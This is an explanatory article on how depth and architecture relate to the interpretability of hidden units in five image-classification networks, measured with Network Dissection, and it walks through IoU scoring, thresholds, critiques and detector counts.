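# How depth and architecture affect the interpretability of hidden layers: AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet compared

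## What are the five networks, and how do they differ?

A convolutional neural network is a program for recognising images. It passes an image through a sequence of layers, each of which applies small grids of numbers, called filters, at every position of the previous layer's output. Training sets those numbers automatically from labelled examples, so nobody decides beforehand what a filter in the middle of the network will respond to. AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet are five designs of this kind, published between 2012 and 2016. Some come in several sizes, and the ones that matter here are VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, where the number counts the layers.

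A network's hidden layers are the layers between the image and the final answer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to measure how much of a hidden layer a person could name. The method labels single components of the layer with the human concept (dog, wheel, brick, red) that each one matches best. The paper covers four of the five networks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) adds DenseNet and reports the most distinct concepts in ResNet and the fewest in AlexNet.

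Researchers look at single components because, if each one stood for one recognisable thing, a person could explain a prediction by listing the few active components. There was some basis for this hope, since earlier researchers had found a component that responds to table lamps in a network that classifies places, and one that responds to bicycle wheels in a network that classifies objects.

### Layers, units and activation maps

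Suppose a 5×5 greyscale image has two black columns (value 0) on the left and three white columns (value 1) on the right. A 3×3 filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down its right column. The filter fits into the image at nine positions. At each position, the layer multiplies each filter number by the pixel under it and adds up the nine products. The sum is 3 when the filter's left column is on black and its right column is on white, and 0 when both are on white. Each row of results is therefore 3, 3, 0, where the 3s mark the positions at which the filter spans the edge between black and white.

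This 3×3 grid of results is an activation map. A unit is one output channel of a convolutional layer, in practice one filter and the map it produces. Most layers then replace negative results with zero, a step called rectification or ReLU. An image with white on the left and black on the right would score −3 at the edge, which becomes 0, so this unit responds to dark-to-light edges but not to light-to-dark ones.

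A layer with four filters has four units, produces four maps and has a width of four. A 3×3 filter in the next layer covers all four maps, so it has 36 numbers. Because the maps here are 3×3, the filter fits at only one position, and its single result depends on all 25 pixels of the original image. The part of the image that affects a unit's result is called its receptive field, which here is 3×3 pixels for units in the first layer and 5×5 for those in the second. Real networks also contain pooling layers, which have no learned numbers and keep only the largest value, or the average, from each small window of a map. Pooling shrinks the maps and makes the receptive fields grow faster. In ResNet-152, a 224×224 image gives maps of 112×112 after the first layer and 7×7 in the last stage.

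Depth is the number of successive layers with learned weights, or one layer's position in that sequence. The count depends on what is included. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) counts 22 layers in GoogLeNet by this rule, 27 with pooling layers, and about 100 if every separate building block is included.

### Five designs, in order of publication

AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2012 round of an annual competition on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by object. The 2011 winner had used shallow feature encodings, whereas AlexNet was a deep convolutional network trained on a very large labelled collection. Its layers form a plain stack, in which five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units, feed three fully connected layers. In the fully connected layers, every output depends on every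 input, and the outputs no longer form a spatial map. The filters of the first layer are large, 11×11 pixels, and move four pixels at a time.

VGG-16 keeps the plain stack of layers but uses 3×3 filters throughout. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) justify this choice in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* by arguing that three such layers in a row have the same 7×7 receptive field as one layer of 7×7 filters. If every layer has $C$ input and $C$ output channels, the three small layers need $3 \times 3^2C^2 = 27C^2$ weights and the one large layer needs $7^2C^2 = 49C^2$, which is 81% more. The three small layers also apply a ReLU three times instead of once, so they can compute more complicated functions. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, whose width starts at 64 channels and doubles in steps to 512, followed by three fully connected layers.

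Simonyan and Zisserman also tested depth fairly cleanly by comparing networks of 11 to 19 layers built on one plan. They measured top-1 error, the share of test images for which the network's top prediction is wrong. In one test setting, it fell from 29.6% at 11 layers to 27.0% at 16, then was 27.3% at 19. They also replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in the 13-layer network with a single 5×5 layer, which kept the receptive field the same. The top-1 error of this shallower network was 7% higher. So, at least for accuracy, depth helped for reasons other than a larger receptive field, though going from 16 to 19 layers brought no further gain.

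GoogLeNet appeared in the same month as VGG but uses branching modules instead of a plain stack of layers. Each of its nine Inception modules sends the same input down four parallel branches: 1×1 filters, 3×3 filters, 5×5 filters and a pooling step. The module then concatenates the maps from all four branches into one wide layer. In the last module, the branches contribute 384, 384, 128 and 128 maps, 1,024 in all. Neighbouring units in one GoogLeNet layer can therefore have quite different receptive fields, unlike those in AlexNet or VGG.

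Large filters need many weights when the input has many maps, so GoogLeNet first uses 1×1 filters to reduce the number of maps. In the last module, going straight from 832 input maps to 128 maps with 5×5 filters would take about 2.7 million weights, whereas reducing the input to 48 maps first takes about 0.19 million in total. Such savings leave GoogLeNet with a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters. Unlike the other four networks, it also had two small extra classifiers attached to its middle during training. Szegedy and colleagues added them to push the middle layers towards features that already distinguish the classes, and removed them after training.

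By 2015, stacking more layers had stopped working. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers and got top-1 errors of 27.94% and 28.54% respectively. Overfitting does not explain the difference, because the deeper network also did worse on its training images. A 34-layer network could match an 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the remaining 16 pass their input through unchanged, so training had failed to find a solution at least as good as the shallower network's.

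Their remedy was the skip connection, a path that carries a layer's input past one or more layers and joins it to their output. In ResNet it joins by addition. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the input to a block of layers and $\mathcal{F}(\mathbf{x})$ is what those layers compute, the block passes on

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathcal{F}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{x}.$$

The layers can now leave the input unchanged by outputting zero, which is easy to learn. Skip connections lowered the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% without adding parameters, compared with 27.88% for an 18-layer network that also had them. ResNet-152 has 50 such blocks of three convolutional layers each, plus one layer at either end. Each block in the last stage has a width of 512 inside and 2,048 at its output. He et al. measured the strength of layer responses in smaller networks and found that each layer changes the signal less when a ResNet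 has more layers. A layer of ResNet-152 therefore probably changes the signal less than a layer of VGG-16, so the ratio of 152 to 16 overstates the difference between the two networks.

ResNet also relies on batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training by their mean and variance over a batch of images. If a unit's activations over the batch have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the network replaces each activation $a$ by

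$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and then applies a scale and a shift that it learns. He and colleagues put this step after every convolution and before the rectification. AlexNet and VGG-16 do without it. So does the original GoogLeNet: batch normalization came in with a successor called Inception-V2, according to the review *Applications of Artificial Neural Networks in Microorganism Image Analysis* (2021).

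DenseNet replaces the addition with concatenation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, divided the network into four dense blocks, and within a block every layer receives the maps of all the layers before it:

$$m_n = H_n(m_0 \,\Vert\, m_1 \,\Vert\, \cdots \,\Vert\, m_{n-1}),$$

where $m_n$ stands for the maps that layer $n$ of the block produces, $m_0$ for the block's input, the double bars for laying maps side by side, and $H_n$ for batch normalization, rectification and convolution, in that order. Suppose that at some position a layer's input has the value 3 and its output the value 2. A skip connection of ResNet's kind passes on 5, and no later layer can tell from the 5 alone that it came from a 3 and a 2. DenseNet passes on both numbers in separate channels. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity*,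 give this as a weakness of addition: the sum may cancel out useful features.

Since no layer overwrites earlier maps, each layer needs to add only a few new ones. The number it adds is called the growth rate, which is 48 in DenseNet-161. The network starts with 96 maps. Its four blocks contain 6, 12, 36 and 24 layers $H_n$, each made of two convolutions, and a transition layer between blocks halves the number of maps. The last block therefore begins with 1,056 maps and ends with $1{,}056 + 24 \times 48 = 2{,}208$. These settings give about 28.5 million weights, not counting the normalization parameters. This is close to the 28.7 million listed in OpenVINO's *densenet-161*, Intel's documentation of a converted copy of the network.

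### The networks side by side

Later networks have long since surpassed the accuracies below. Top-1 accuracy is the share of ImageNet test images for which the network's best guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among its five best guesses.

| Network | Year | Layers with weights | Units in the last convolutional stage | Batch normalization | ImageNet accuracy, top-1 / top-5 (historical) |
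|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 256 | no | 59.3% / 81.8% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 512 | no | 71.93% / 90.67% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 22 | 1,024 | no | not given / 90.85% |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 152 | 2,048 | yes | 78.57% / 94.29% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2016 | 161 | 2,208 | yes | 77.55% / 93.92% |

Small gaps in the last column mean little. The figures for VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 come from one comparison by He and colleagues, with predictions averaged over ten crops of each image. AlexNet's come from Simonyan and Zisserman, and DenseNet-161's from OpenVINO. The number of crops alone can change a result by two points. GoogLeNet's top-5 error is 10.07% with one crop, 9.15% with ten and 7.89% with 144. GoogLeNet is slightly ahead of VGG-16 in the table, but Simonyan and Zisserman used a more thorough test procedure and got VGG-16 down to 7.2%, lower than GoogLeNet's best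 single-network figure. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 are also too close to rank. If the OpenVINO figure rests on a single crop, as its description of the input suggests, using ten would probably close most of the gap, since doing so cut the top-1 error of the related DenseNet-201 by a full point.

The depth and width columns matter more for interpretability, and they rank the five networks in the same order, with deeper networks also being wider in their last stage. The two deepest are also the only two with batch normalization. If a measure of interpretability rises from AlexNet to ResNet, the comparison alone is not enough to determine whether depth, width or some detail of the design is responsible. The accuracy experiments on VGG and ResNet were more informative because they changed one thing and held the rest fixed. Width is also harder to define for the newer designs. The final layer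 of DenseNet-161 computes only 48 maps, and the other 2,160 in the table's figure come from earlier layers.

What a network's units respond to depends on its training as well as its design. AlexNet trained on pictures of objects has different units from AlexNet trained on pictures of places. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared networks trained on three sets of images. The version of ImageNet they used has 1.2 million images in 1,000 object classes, some as narrow as a single breed of dog. The other two sets come from Places, a collection labelled by kind of scene, such as kitchen, living room or coast. Places205 has 2.4 million images of 205 kinds of scene, and Places365 has 1.6 million images of 365 kinds. All the networks in the architecture comparison were trained from scratch. AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet have versions for all three sets, but ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 have versions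 only for ImageNet and Places365, so all five can be compared only on those two.

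## How is a concept detector found and counted?

Network Dissection measures how well a unit's strongest activations outline a concept in photographs. It needs photographs with many concepts already outlined, a rule for turning the unit's activation map into an outline, and a score for how well the two outlines match. The method only passes images through a trained network, so it needs no further training and works on any convolutional layer.

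### The labelled photographs

The outlines come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It contains about 60,000 images, and its concepts fall into six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | generated automatically |
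| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |

The rows add up to 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197 and do not explain the difference. Words that belong to more than one category may account for it.

Each collection had its own list of labels, so Bau and colleagues merged them until every concept corresponded to one English word. They joined synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 overly general synonyms (such as "machine" for "car") and dropped labels with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels in Broden, so one originally labelled "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" if the cat is black. Labels for objects, parts and materials apply to individual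 pixels, while labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole image. An algorithm gives every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

### From activations to a label

Take one unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For each image it produces a 14×14 map, which holds 196 activations, so 60,000 images yield about 11.8 million. Network Dissection picks out the largest of these by setting a threshold $T_k$ for unit $k$ such that

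$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005,$$

where $a_k$ is the unit's activation at a random position in a random image. Only 0.5% of the activations exceed the threshold, which here means about 59,000. Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with weak activations overall has as many values above the line as a unit with strong ones.

A 14×14 map is too coarse to compare with pixel-level outlines, so the method enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation. Each new pixel gets an average of the nearest known values, weighted by closeness, so a pixel halfway between activations of 2 and 6 gets 4. The pixels whose interpolated value reaches $T_k$ form the unit's mask, which covers about 0.5% of all the pixels in Broden.

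Now let $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ be the part of the mask that lies in image $\mathbf{x}$, and $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ the pixels of that image that carry the label of concept $c$. The score for the match is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both the mask and the labelled region, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one of them. The score is 1 if the mask and the region match exactly in every image and 0 if they never overlap. Both counts are summed over all images before dividing, so a unit's score drops for every image that contains the concept but leaves the unit's activation below the threshold.

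Not every collection in Broden has labels of every kind. A photograph from ADE may show a striped sofa, but ADE has no texture labels, so it would be unfair to count a "striped" unit's response to the sofa as an error. The sums therefore include only images with at least one label from the same category as $c$, as *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* explains.

A unit is a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the unit gets only the label with the highest IoU.

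In a made-up example, a dataset has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, all with labels in every category. One unit's mask covers 50,000 of the 10 million pixels.

| Concept | Pixels with the label | Overlap with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 80,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 | 0.182 |
| bedroom | 200,000 | 16,000 | 234,000 | 0.068 |
| yellow | 900,000 | 30,000 | 920,000 | 0.033 |

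For "lamp", the union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 110,000 pixels, and 20,000 divided by 110,000 is 0.182. Both "lamp" and "bedroom" exceed 0.04, so the unit becomes a lamp detector. More of the mask lies on yellow pixels (60%) than on lamps (40%), but "yellow" falls below the threshold because the mask misses 870,000 other yellow pixels. A broad label can therefore score badly even if it fits most of what activates the unit.

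Suppose the layer has three more units, whose best scores are 0.09 for "lamp", 0.06 for "tree" and 0.03 for "dog". Three of the four units are detectors, but they detect only two different concepts, so the layer has two unique detectors. Its ratio of unique detectors is 2/4, or 0.5.

Duplicates can be very common. Zhou and colleagues counted 774 object detectors in a ResNet trained on Places, but these covered only 84 different objects. In their longer paper, they use the number of unique detectors as the main measure of a network's interpretability because it reflects how varied the concepts are, though they concede that it might favour large networks.

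### What does a score of 0.04 require?

A cut-off of 0.04 looks low, but even the best units score far below 1. The thirty units that Bau and colleagues selected as examples for their project page score between 0.058 and 0.293. Scores are low partly because every unit's mask is the same size, however much of the dataset its concept covers.

This sets a limit on the score. The papers do not state the limit, and what follows is a separate calculation from the definition of IoU. Suppose the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers a larger share $p$. The overlap cannot be larger than the mask, and the union cannot be smaller than the concept, so

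$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{0.005}{p}.$$

The IoU can exceed 0.04 only if $p < 0.005/0.04 = 0.125$, so a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can never have a detector, even if the whole mask lies on it. For a rare concept, with $p$ below 0.5%, the IoU is at most $p/0.005$, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot have a detector either.

The same algebra gives the share of the mask that must lie on a concept for the score to reach 0.04.

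| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

If a concept covers 0.5% of the dataset's pixels, a randomly placed mask would have about 0.5% of its pixels on that concept. To pass the 0.04 cut-off, a unit needs 7.7%, about fifteen times as much, so it is unlikely to pass by luck. But it can pass with more than 90% of its mask on other things. If the concept covers 10% of the pixels, the unit needs about 81% of its mask on the concept. The same cut-off therefore requires a much closer match for common concepts than for rare ones.

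This affects colours most. Each pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels and can score at most 0.055. No unit can count as a detector for a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, so the count of colour detectors probably understates how many units respond to common colours.

This calculation simplifies by computing every IoU over the whole of Broden. The real sums run only over images with labels in the concept's category, and the mask may cover more or less than 0.5% of those images' pixels. This hardly matters for colours, since every pixel has a colour label, but it could matter a lot for textures. With 47 textures and about 140 images each, at most 6,600 images, or 11% of Broden, have texture labels. If a unit's entire mask fell on those images, it would cover about 4.5% of their pixels, and the limit would be nine times higher.

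### Why count single units?

A layer's activations at one position form a list of numbers, one per unit, but each number need not correspond to one concept. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and others reported that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If this were true, there would be little point in counting concept detectors, because the units would be an arbitrary choice among many equally good sets of directions. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the units with random mixtures and running Network Dissection again.

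A small example shows what such a replacement does. Suppose a layer has two units, with activation $d$ for dogs and $w$ for wheels. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into

$$u_1 = \frac{d + w}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{w - d}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new unit $u_1$ responds to both dogs and wheels, so neither label fits it well. But the rotation loses no information, because $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals $d$. A later layer could undo the rotation and classify images as before.

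Bau and colleagues did the same with the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. They drew a random rotation $Q$ of 256-dimensional space, so that every new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. They also tried partial rotations between no change and the full $Q$, and the count fell further as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. Both lost many detectors, and the Places365 version, which had more to begin with, lost more.

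In principle the rotation does not reduce accuracy, since the next layer can apply the inverse. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn to work with rotated units. They froze the convolutional layers of AlexNet trained on Places365, rotated their final output at random, and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, 51.7% after retraining on the rotated output, and 51.9% after retraining on the original output.

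So the number of detectors in a network can be almost unrelated to its accuracy. The rotation test also gives a reason to study single units, because training evidently aligns them with nameable concepts far more often than chance would. But the test compares single units only with random mixtures of units, so it cannot rule out that some carefully chosen mixture might match a concept better than any single unit does.

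Judging a unit by its few strongest images can be misleading. Among the rotated units in this experiment, Zhou and colleagues found a mixture whose strongest images consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the original head detector.

### Thresholds and missing concepts

Both thresholds are choices, and the labels depend heavily on the activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues varied it in AlexNet's conv5 from the top 0.25% of activations to the top 4%. A threshold stricter than 0.5% missed some objects, while looser ones shifted the labels towards colours, textures and large regions. At 0.5%, one example unit is labelled a detector for paintings and another a detector for horses, but at looser settings the best label for both is "brown". They chose 0.5% because it brings out the more specific concept.

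The limit on IoU explains part of this shift. If the mask covers 4% of the pixels, the highest possible score for an average colour rises from 0.055 to 0.44, so colours can compete with other concepts. The horse unit's two labels are also compatible, because its strongest activations fall on horses and its moderately strong ones fall on brown things in general. A Network Dissection label describes only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations.

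Both 2017 papers report that changing the 0.04 cut-off alters the number of detectors in every network but leaves the networks in the same order, which is necessary for comparing architectures. However, neither paper gives counts for other cut-offs to support this.

The method also misses a unit if Broden has no label for what it responds to. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of the corner of a room, which is hard to name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is so specific that a unit for it would match "chair" poorly. The method also overlooks groups of units that represent a concept jointly. An enlarged mask can be a few pixels off if the unit responds to something away from the centre of its receptive field. These errors mostly lower the count, so a low count does not prove that a layer is hard to interpret. They would distort a comparison between networks if some designs had, say,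 more units for very specific things than others.

Sometimes a unit gets a Broden label that differs from how people describe it, instead of getting no label. People described one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer as a detector of windows, but its best match in Broden was the texture "chequered". Human raters accepted the labels more often for units in the last layer than for units in the first.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) revised this method. It used the top 1% of activations and kept the 4% cut-off for IoU, but replaced Broden with a segmentation network, which outlines concepts in any image automatically. The network covers 1,825 concepts, including extra ones for the top, bottom, left and right half of each object. By the calculation above, the larger mask raises the limit for common concepts from 12.5% of the pixels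 to 25%. However, the network's outlines are inaccurate, with a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. Counts from the 2017 and 2020 versions are not comparable.

A single label can also hide a unit's response to other concepts. In a GoogLeNet trained on Places365, one unit responds to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids. Later researchers allowed logical combinations as labels, such as "(cat or car) and white". La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) still score such labels by IoU in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* and describe 0.5% as the common threshold.

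However, the search is much harder. Network Dissection can try every concept in Broden, but trying every combination takes about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations in a standard setting. Earlier work used shortcuts, and La Rosa and Gilpin found that 10 to 40% of the resulting labels were not the best available when concepts overlapped. Longer labels also make the 0.04 cut-off easier to pass. Single concepts are still allowed as labels, so the best label can never score lower than the best single concept.

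### Are the labelled units really detectors?

In ordinary language, a bus detector should respond to most buses and to few other things. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that units labelled as detectors do not meet this standard. They took the units that Zhou and colleagues had already labelled "bus" and recorded their responses to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each class. Three of the classes are kinds of bus, so 300 of the photographs show buses. The precision in the table below is the share of buses among the 100 images that activated a unit most strongly. The averages are calculated from the values for individual units.

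| Network and training data | "Bus" units | IoU | Precision | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | 7 | 0.04–0.15 | 0.08–0.53 | 0.25 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 17 | 0.04–0.17 | 0.00–0.41 | 0.12 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.04–0.11 | 0.00–0.58 | 0.14 |

Even for the best of these 49 units, 42 of the top 100 images don't show a bus. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses has no bus among its top 100 images.

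Gale and colleagues also examined AlexNet in more detail, including its fully connected layers, which Network Dissection does not cover. One unit there is a precise detector of monarch butterflies only at its highest activations. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, but those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the data, and 72 others do not activate the unit at all. When the activation threshold is low enough to catch most of the monarchs, over 99% of the images above it show something else.

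These results show that the labels overstate what the units do if "detector" is taken literally. They are weaker evidence against Network Dissection as a measure. Buses appear in only 0.3% of the test images, so a precision of 0.53 is still about 177 times what chance would give. The test also concerns whole images, while IoU measures where in an image a unit responds. Two of the three networks were trained on scenes rather than on ImageNet's pictures of single objects.

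In 2020, Bau and colleagues published a test similar to that of Gale and colleagues, whom they do not cite, with an apparently opposite result. They used a VGG-16 trained on Places365, which has a unit whose IoU with "airplane" is 0.09. They set a threshold on the unit's peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others, and reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it.

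The two findings are compatible. If both shares are 85.6%, then in a set with one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the unit would flag about 1.7 of the two airplanes and 144 of the 998 other images. Roughly 99% of the flagged images would be false alarms, much as with the butterfly unit. The unit looks poor when false alarms are measured as a share of flagged images, but good when they are measured as a share of all images without airplanes. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the required standard is a matter of terminology, but suggest that a detector should produce more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

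Another kind of evidence comes from removing units. Bau and colleagues set units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to zero and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four most important units were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. Without them, balanced accuracy for ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and without the top 20 it fell to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 of the 512 units left, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%.

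The pattern held across all 365 kinds of scene, and units that mattered to more scenes tended to have higher IoU scores. The network thus uses the labelled units to recognise scenes, and the labels of the ski resort units make sense for recognising ski resorts. Gale and colleagues had already argued, in discussing an earlier removal study, that a unit may respond to some unnamed feature that merely occurs more often with the object. Removing such a unit would also harm recognition of that object, so these results do not refute their argument.

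A concept detector is therefore best understood as a unit that matches one concept clearly better than chance, but it does not reliably show whether the concept is present. For comparing networks, it matters more whether the label means the same thing in each of them. The averages in the table suggest that it may not, since the "bus" units of VGG-16 are about twice as precise as those of GoogLeNet. But "bus" adds only one to the number of unique detectors, however many units share the label, and the most precise bus units of the three networks are fairly close, at 0.53, 0.41 and 0.58. This evidence is limited because it covers only one concept.

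### Does IoU favour the right label?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 scores for how well a label matches a unit, including IoU. Their introductory example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the first three, so the right label is "pet". If the score is the share of active images that show the concept, "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score of 1. If it is the share of the concept's images that activate the unit, "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get 1. IoU is 1 only for "pet", with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

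Two tests check whether a score falls when a correct label is made worse, as a sound score should. The first randomly deletes half of the label's occurrences in the data, which imitates a label that is too specific. The second adds random false occurrences until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too general. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests. IoU fell for 93.6% of units after the deletions and for 99.8% after the additions, averaged over vision and language models. Only five of the 18 scores passed.

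One of the failures affects much of the research on these networks. Many researchers, including Bau and colleagues in 2017, checked labels by showing people the images that activated a unit most strongly and asking whether the label fitted. This in effect measures the share of activating images that show the concept. It cannot detect that a label is too general, and in the second test its score did not fall for any unit. High approval from raters is therefore weaker evidence for a label than it seems, although low approval is still evidence against it.

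Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good score. They also compared the scores on units whose true concept they knew, such as those in a network's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. A score did well if it ranked correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones, with 1 as the best possible result. IoU reached 0.81, behind plain correlation at 0.88. They attribute this to turning activations into a yes-or-no mask, which discards information and relies on a threshold that cannot suit every unit equally well. Network Dissection uses the same 0.5% threshold for every unit. The tests don't assess the 0.04 cut-off or the count of unique detectors, since they only check whether a score is higher for a unit's correct label than for incorrect ones.

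## Which network has the most distinct detectors, and is depth the reason?

ResNet-152 has the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues found this order by running Network Dissection on versions of the five networks trained on ImageNet and on Places. Bau and colleagues had already found the same order for the four networks other than DenseNet. VGG-16 comes first when the networks are ranked by the ratio of unique detectors to units.

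Both papers link the ranking to depth. Bau and colleagues write that deeper architectures "appear to allow greater interpretability". Zhou and colleagues are similarly cautious when they present the ranking, and they note that the networks also differ in layer structure, but later in the paper they state without qualification that interpretability increases with depth. The ranking is weak evidence for this because the deeper networks also tend to be wider, and a wider layer has more units that could match a concept.

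### The counts

Both papers show the totals only as bars in a chart, and their slides give no exact totals for VGG-16, GoogLeNet or DenseNet-161. Exact numbers are available for AlexNet and ResNet-152, but they cover only objects, not parts, scenes, materials, textures or colours. Zhou and colleagues published them in a short workshop paper, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated them in their slides, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*. The three columns on the right are calculated from those numbers.

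| Network and training data | Units | Object detectors | Different objects | Share of units that detect objects | Detectors per object | Different objects per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | 256 | 81 | 40 | 32% | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 38% | 9.2 | 0.04 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 19% | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 42% | 11.4 | 0.04 |

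When both networks are trained on Places, ResNet-152 has eight times as many units as AlexNet and almost ten times as many object detectors, but its detectors cover only about twice as many objects. Most of the extra detectors are duplicates. The object with the most detectors is the airplane in ResNet-152 and water in AlexNet. When the networks are trained on ImageNet, dogs have the most detectors in both.

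A network outlines an object hardly any better when it has more detectors for it. For the object classes in ResNet-152, Zhou and colleagues compared the number of detectors with their average IoU and found a correlation of 0.08, which they call weakly positive but which is close to zero.

The counts may also be slightly too high. The sample script that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released with their code counts a unit once in every category where its best score exceeds 0.04, not just in the category of its best label. A lamp detector that also scores above 0.04 for "bedroom" would count as both an object detector and a scene detector. If the published charts come from this script, some of the object detectors in the table may have a scene or a texture as their best label. This would affect all the networks, though not necessarily equally.

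Chance variation between training runs is a smaller concern. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places205 three more times from different random starting weights, and both the total number of detectors and the number of unique ones were similar. They did not repeat this for the other networks, so it is unclear whether a small gap, such as one between neighbours in the ranking, would remain after retraining.

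### What counts as the last layer?

The phrase "last convolutional layer" covers rather different things in the five networks. According to the list of layers in Bau and colleagues' code, they measured the following:

| Network | Layer | Units | How the network produces these maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | conv5 | 256 | one convolution |
| VGG-16 | conv5_3 | 512 | one convolution |
| GoogLeNet | inception_5b | 1,024 | four branches laid side by side |
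| ResNet-152 | res5c | 2,048 | a block's output added to its input |

DenseNet is missing from this list. Zhou and colleagues must have measured something much wider than its last single convolution, which produces only 48 maps. A slide by Bau and colleagues shows eight DenseNet units, labelled horse, bus, car, bed, toilet, bakery shop, wheel and cobwebbed. Their numbers range from 529 to 1016, so the layer has more than a thousand units.

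The obvious candidate for the measured layer is the full output of the last block, which has 2,208 maps. But none of the eight example units has a number above 1016, and the chance of that in a random sample from 2,208 units would be $(1016/2208)^8$, or about 0.2%. The numbers fit better with the 1,056 maps that enter the last block, so the measured layer may be the one that feeds it. It could also be the full output, with all eight examples coming from those 1,056 maps, which come first when the block lays its maps side by side. The examples are hand-picked, so they cannot settle the question.

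### Depth and width give the same order

| Rank by unique detectors | Network | Layers with weights | Units in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 |
| 2 | DenseNet-161 | 161 | 2,208 |
| 3 | VGG-16 | 16 | 512 |
| 4 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 1,024 |
| 5 | AlexNet | 8 | 256 |

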